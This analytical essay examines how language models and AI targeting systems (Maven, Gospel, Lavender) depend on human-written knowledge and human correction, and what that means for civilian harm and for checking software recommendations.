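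In 2023 the writer Colin Fraser gave ChatGPT a version of the Monty Hall problem in which the doors were made of glass. ChatGPT still advised switching, although the contestant could see the car. About a year later, models answered correctly. Collins and Thorne suppose that people had discussed Fraser's version online or that developers had corrected the answer by hand.

To check this they needed a version that nobody had discussed. In late April 2025 they asked 20 models whether the contestant should switch if a few survivors were playing the game after the apocalypse. A survivor may well prefer the goat. If a car is worth c and a goat is worth g, then on average

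staying is worth c/3 + 2g/3

switching is worth 2c/3 + g/3

and switching is better by (c − g)/3. The contestant should therefore switch only if the car is worth more than the goat.

All 20 models advised switching. Some mentioned the apocalypse, but only to say that the odds were unchanged or to set the scene. Of 14 people who replied, Collins and Thorne set aside two who gave no explanation and two who argued with the original solution. The other ten all considered that a goat might be worth more than a car. One ended with "It's about context, innit?", and another proposed taking the goat that the host had already revealed.

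The difference is large, but the two groups took different tests. Collins and Thorne explained the original puzzle and its solution to the people before asking the new question, so anyone would suspect that the added apocalypse mattered. The models received only the new question. The 20 models came from about ten companies, and six were OpenAI's, so they were not 20 independent attempts. It was also reasonable to read the question as one about odds, since people who ask about Monty Hall nearly always want to know them.

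Collins and Thorne did not examine what the models had trained on, so their explanation of the improvement is a plausible guess. One of their trials counts against it. Collins told ChatGPT that the goats had defecated on their way into the boxes, which would presumably leave a trail to each goat, and ChatGPT handled the puzzle perfectly. Collins and Thorne say they do not know how it did so.

They have better evidence for another kind of failure, which they call overshadowing. Schrödinger's thought experiment, in which a cat in a box is both alive and dead, is so famous that a model may answer the famous question instead of the one it was asked. Another writer, Nikhil Anand, told GPT-4o that someone had put a dead cat into a box with a radioactive isotope, and asked how likely the cat was to be alive a day later. It answered 50 per cent. People do this too. The drone crew over Uruzgan had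 such a fixed idea of a Taliban convoy that even the passengers' prayers seemed to confirm it.

### Success that depends on what people write

Developers have replaced the models that Collins and Thorne tested, so the results describe models from early 2025. Repeating the apocalypse puzzle would settle little, because Collins and Thorne expected models to solve it within a year or two of publication. If a model solves it now, they can say it learned the answer from their paper. Testing their view requires an unpublished puzzle.

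Mathematics has problems of this kind. By 2026 the best models could solve research-level problems whose answers had been kept unpublished, so they could not have relied on published discussion of those answers. This goes against the paper's broad claim that models fail as soon as they meet new kinds of question. Collins and Thorne have a partial reply, since they expect machines to do well in fields where everyone agrees on the rules and progress consists of solving set puzzles. Mathematics fits this description better than most subjects, but judging what counts as excessive harm to civilians does not fit it, because the officers in the proportionality experiment could not agree on an answer.

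Collins and Thorne conclude that the intelligence is in the humans and not in the models. This may be right about who deserves the credit, but an army is concerned with whether the model identifies things correctly. If a model identifies a water pump because thousands of people have described water pumps, the people beside the pump are as safe as if it had worked the answer out alone. A medical student also gets most of her knowledge from other people. Collins and Thorne say that they will not take up the possibility that human understanding amounts to much the same thing, so they do not answer this objection. Lowney's comparison of neural networks with tacit knowing also seems to support it.

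Their argument does show the limits of this kind of success. A model that learns from people's writing needs people to keep writing down what matters. It will lag behind any group whose practice changes faster than its records, and it will follow those records even if somebody corrupts them. Collins and Thorne asked their panel of models whether vaccines cause autism, and every model correctly answered no. The American government has commissioned new research on the question, so Collins and Thorne plan to keep asking to see whether a change in the published literature changes the answers. A targeting staff could run the same check on its own software after every revision of its database.

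In June 2026 Collins, Thorne and their colleagues sorted the failures of language models into 13 kinds, with an example of each, and traced them all mainly to the sources from which models get their information. Three kinds are failures of reflexivity, which means judging one's own expertise before making a claim. Four arise from the way models deal with people, and six are simple technical mistakes, which are presumably the easiest to repair without socialisation. The examples do not show how often each failure happens. For targeting, the failures of reflexivity matter most. An analyst who says "I don't know what people do in that field at night" has told the commander something important, and a system that always supplies a best guess will hide that lack of knowledge.

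Collins and Thorne concede that developers could conceivably place a model inside a community of experts, where it could learn from their talk as Collins did over 45 years among the physicists. They think that, like Collins, it would still lack a general apprenticeship in physics before the specialised one. They also warn against feeding models speech from everywhere, because scientists keep their conversations useful partly by controlling who takes part.

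Targeting staffs already keep much of their talk in radio recordings and typed messages. If developers trained a model on the Uruzgan crew's exchanges, it might learn that "possible" goes in front of "child", and that a twelve-year-old is an adolescent. It would then have picked up part of the crew's working standard, which no manual contained, and that part helped to kill the passengers. If machines can learn from talk, tacit standards become easier to move out of a group, but somebody still has to decide whether a particular group's standard deserves copying.

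### Maven and the soldiers who corrected it

The US Department of Defense began Project Maven in 2017 to apply artificial intelligence to its drone and satellite images. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, studied how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps turned it into the Maven Smart System. Her team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors and watched one of the exercises in which they developed the software together.

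The system collects data from many sensors and applies computer vision, software that has learned from labelled pictures to recognise objects such as tanks. It highlights images for intelligence analysts to review. If an analyst agrees that an image shows a target, the system sends a strike request to the people who can approve it, then to a firing unit, and afterwards stores the damage assessment. Soldiers can choose which algorithms to apply. On this account, people identify and approve every target, and the software saves them searching and typing.

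Probasco reports that the corps matched the performance of the American targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war, widely regarded as the most efficient in US military history, with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. This compares an exercise against practice targets with a real war, so the saving in a real campaign may be smaller. At the Army's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour, 20 people who shared the work equally would have

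20 × 3,600 / 1,000 = 72 seconds

of one person's time for each decision. That may be plenty for dismissing an empty field. It is very little for a house, and a second person's check would have to come out of the same 72 seconds.

In tests that Bloomberg reported in 2024, the software identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for the corps's own analysts, though it may have improved since. A program that is less accurate than a person could still help by finding things for that person to look at. The danger is that a busy analyst will probably never see what it does not highlight. Somebody must also decide how confident the software has to be before it highlights an image. Probasco left out the system's details because the military was still using it, so outsiders cannot tell whether the corps, a contractor or each analyst makes that decision.

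Soldiers told her that they once noticed an algorithm doing worse as the weather changed. It still worked, but they knew it could do better, and they quickly improved it with the developers. The corps ran development in 90-day cycles, with exercises to test whether the latest changes had helped. The standard for a good identification came from experienced soldiers, who kept correcting the machine. Under the weaker version of Collins's argument, any copy of a group's judgment should be corrected in this way. However, soldiers can learn from an exercise which objects were tanks, but not whether a man with a spade was a farmer. Their commander also measured progress by how efficiently they found and struck targets, so the corrections would mostly have served that purpose.

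The Pentagon is making Maven a formal programme with a role across its regional commands, according to *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026), published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). CSET also published Probasco's study. Commands in places with different vehicles, roads and weather will receive software that one corps spent years correcting. If it performs as well there, most of what the soldiers taught it could be transferred. If it performs worse until its new users correct it, they will have learned how much of its performance depended on the corps.

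### Gospel and Lavender

Much less is certain about the Israeli systems. Israel's army has confirmed that it uses a system called Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, to produce targets faster. The system recommends buildings and other sites, which the army says its analysts then check. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in 2023 that the army used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the system produced 100 in a day. The accuracy of those targets is not public.

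In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call reported on another system, Lavender, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said it scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It had learned from data about known members and looked for people who resembled them, for example by changing phones often or sharing a chat group with a known militant. At its peak it marked about 37,000 people as suspects. The officers said commanders allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths to kill one junior suspect, a limit chosen by people, like the American one in Iraq in 2003.

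The army denied much of this. It said it had no artificial intelligence system that identified terrorists or predicted whether someone was one, that Lavender was a database for comparing sources of intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. But the Guardian found a recorded talk from 2023 in which the head of artificial intelligence at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a tool of this general kind. The tool ranked people by their similarity to known members of a group, and staff then chose a threshold. He added that people made the decisions. The talk makes it credible that the technique existed, but it does not confirm how the army used it in the war that began that October.

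If the officers are right, people made the important choices. They decided whom to count as a member. An officer who had worked with the developers said that they used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. A program that learned from those examples would go on to find more people like civil defence workers. People also chose the cut-off, and the officers said that the number of suspects kept changing because it depended on where the army set it.

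An invented example shows what lowering the bar involves. Suppose that a territory has 30,000 fighters and 500,000 other men. At a strict cut-off the program marks 90 per cent of the fighters and 1 per cent of the others, which is 27,000 fighters and 5,000 others. At a looser one it marks 95 per cent and 3 per cent, which is 28,500 fighters and 15,000 others. Lowering the bar has therefore added 1,500 fighters and 10,000 other men, and only

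1,500 / 11,500 ≈ 13 per cent

of the people it added are fighters. By the earlier rule, which compared the cost of killing a farmer with that of sparing a bomber, attacking all of these extra people makes sense only if sparing a fighter is nearly seven times as bad as killing a man who is not one. Whoever lowered the bar might have been thinking only about the length of the list.

Staff reportedly checked several hundred of Lavender's results and found about 90 per cent correct, after which the army approved its wide use. A 10 per cent error rate would mean about 3,700 mistaken names out of 37,000. The true figure could be higher, because a reviewer who also counted civil defence workers as operatives would have marked those cases correct. Only a reviewer with a different definition of an operative would have caught that error.

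Some officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. Checking 37,000 people at that speed would take about 206 hours, which six people could finish within a week. At ten minutes each, it would take more than 6,000 hours. The West Point cadets could reject an algorithm's mistakes because they could look at the aircraft, but a reviewer who sees only a name and a score has nothing comparable to look at. A reviewer who confirms only the person's sex leaves the question of membership to the program.

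Tollast and colleagues report that scholars disagree about the cause of harm in such cases. Some hold that an army will use these systems according to its existing commitment to the law, and point to Israel's past tolerance of Palestinian civilian deaths. Others think the systems carry risks of their own. The officers' account supports both views. People chose the definition, the cut-off and the 20 seconds, so the army, not the software, set the permissive standard. But when analysts took days to build one target file, their slowness also limited how many people the army could attack. Like the laser builders' short lead, this slowness had a useful effect that nobody had designed, and the software removed it.

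Such software also makes part of the standard more explicit. A patrol can drift from requiring 90 per cent certainty to requiring 60 without anyone noticing, whereas software stores its cut-off as a number and can record who changed it and when. An investigator with access to that record could ask why the cut-off was changed. But the number is hard to interpret without knowing what the score measures, which depends on the examples somebody chose for training.

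### Fewer people, later in the process

*Fighting with Data* (Pfaff 2026), an Army War College monograph published in August, describes how such software changes a staff's work, based on four years of observing the 18th Airborne Corps's experiments. Staff used to collect reports, compare them and put together a picture of the enemy. The new systems do much of this, and the staff spend more of their time asking what the picture means, what matters and how much risk to accept.

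Pfaff borrows a distinction between puzzles and mysteries. Identifying a vehicle is a puzzle, because more data can help to answer it. Working out what the enemy intends is a mystery, because more data may not settle it and the staff may never learn whether they were right. He wants machines to concentrate on the puzzles and people on the mysteries. But how the puzzles are solved often determines how people see the mystery. If the software has already labelled an object as a rifle, an officer considering what its owner intends starts by assuming that it is one.

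Pfaff recognises this danger. People who hand over more of the mental work may lose sight of how the machine reached its conclusions, and so become less able to notice when those conclusions do not fit the situation. He cites a program that seemed good at telling huskies from wolves until researchers found that it was responding to snow in the background. A good record does not reassure him much, because a system can be right for reasons that do not hold elsewhere. For plans and forecasts, there may be nothing to check a machine's answer against.

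His own view of knowledge partly resembles Collins's. He holds that a targeting staff's knowledge comes from exchanges between its members, and he follows studies of ships' crews and physics laboratories in counting charts and instruments as parts of the system. He proposes to judge a staff and its software together by how well they fit their surroundings, which means asking whether they present the battlefield clearly, help people form sound explanations and improve with feedback. This suits the evidence that groups have to keep correcting their machines. But his idea of fit comes from living things competing to survive, and a staff could outfight its enemy while killing many civilians. The test would protect civilians only if the army had made sparing them one of its aims.

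Pfaff's monograph supports its argument with observations, but it does not compare the decisions of staffs with and without the software. It also relies heavily on an unpublished paper by Joseph O'Callaghan, the officer whom Probasco credits with leading Maven's development for artillery. O'Callaghan knows the system very well, but he also has strong reasons to view it favourably.

Tollast and colleagues, who interviewed officials, serving personnel and industry experts in Britain, are more doubtful. They expect these systems to reduce the number of targeting staff and push decisions down the ranks. During the campaigns against terrorism, ministers and senior commanders grew used to following sensitive operations closely. They cannot follow hundreds of strikes a day that way, so mid-level and even junior commanders would have to decide most of them, and politicians would answer for choices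 they had not made. A junior commander would have less advice than the board that considered the fuel depot, and a machine's recommendation might replace much of that advice.

One of the principles behind Britain's Digital Targeting Web is "automation by default, human by exception", which requires something to recognise the exceptions. Waymo's cars can often do this because a dead traffic light looks different from a working one. But a farmer digging by the road at two in the morning may look exactly like someone planting a bomb, so the software would register no uncertainty and would not refer him to a person. People would review the cases the software flags as unusual, and the mistakes that matter most may be in the cases it doesn't flag.

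Several of the practitioners whom Tollast and colleagues interviewed doubted that such rigorous legal and ethical safeguards were necessary, because their enemies would not observe any. Collins's theory places the standard of judgment in this community. If the people who correct the software share this doubt, the software will come to reflect it. Defence and technology companies, including Thales and Leonardo, helped fund the research, but its conclusions are hardly promotional.

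The case for the software rests on capacity as well as impatience. JAPCC, the NATO-accredited air power institute, argues that the alliance cannot currently handle the hundreds of targets a day that a war against an equal opponent would bring. Without better tools, a small staff would have to rush its decisions or leave enemy units free to attack. Software that found tanks quickly could also give people more time to assess houses, if commanders let them use the time that way.

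Allies may each build their own system. Tollast and colleagues warn that one ally's software could classify a site as a legitimate target when another ally had marked it as too dangerous to strike because of the civilians nearby. Germany and Italy could put their differences over NATO's doctrine in writing, but two programs trained on different examples could disagree about thousands of places without anybody noticing until one of those disagreements led to a strike.

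Tollast and colleagues also note that there is little public data on whether human checks catch the errors. Armies could collect it, because targeting software can record every score, how long each reviewer took and which recommendations they rejected. If investigators visited a random sample of the sites, including some that the staff had decided not to strike, an army could find out whether reviewers who took ten minutes made fewer mistakes than those who took 20 seconds.
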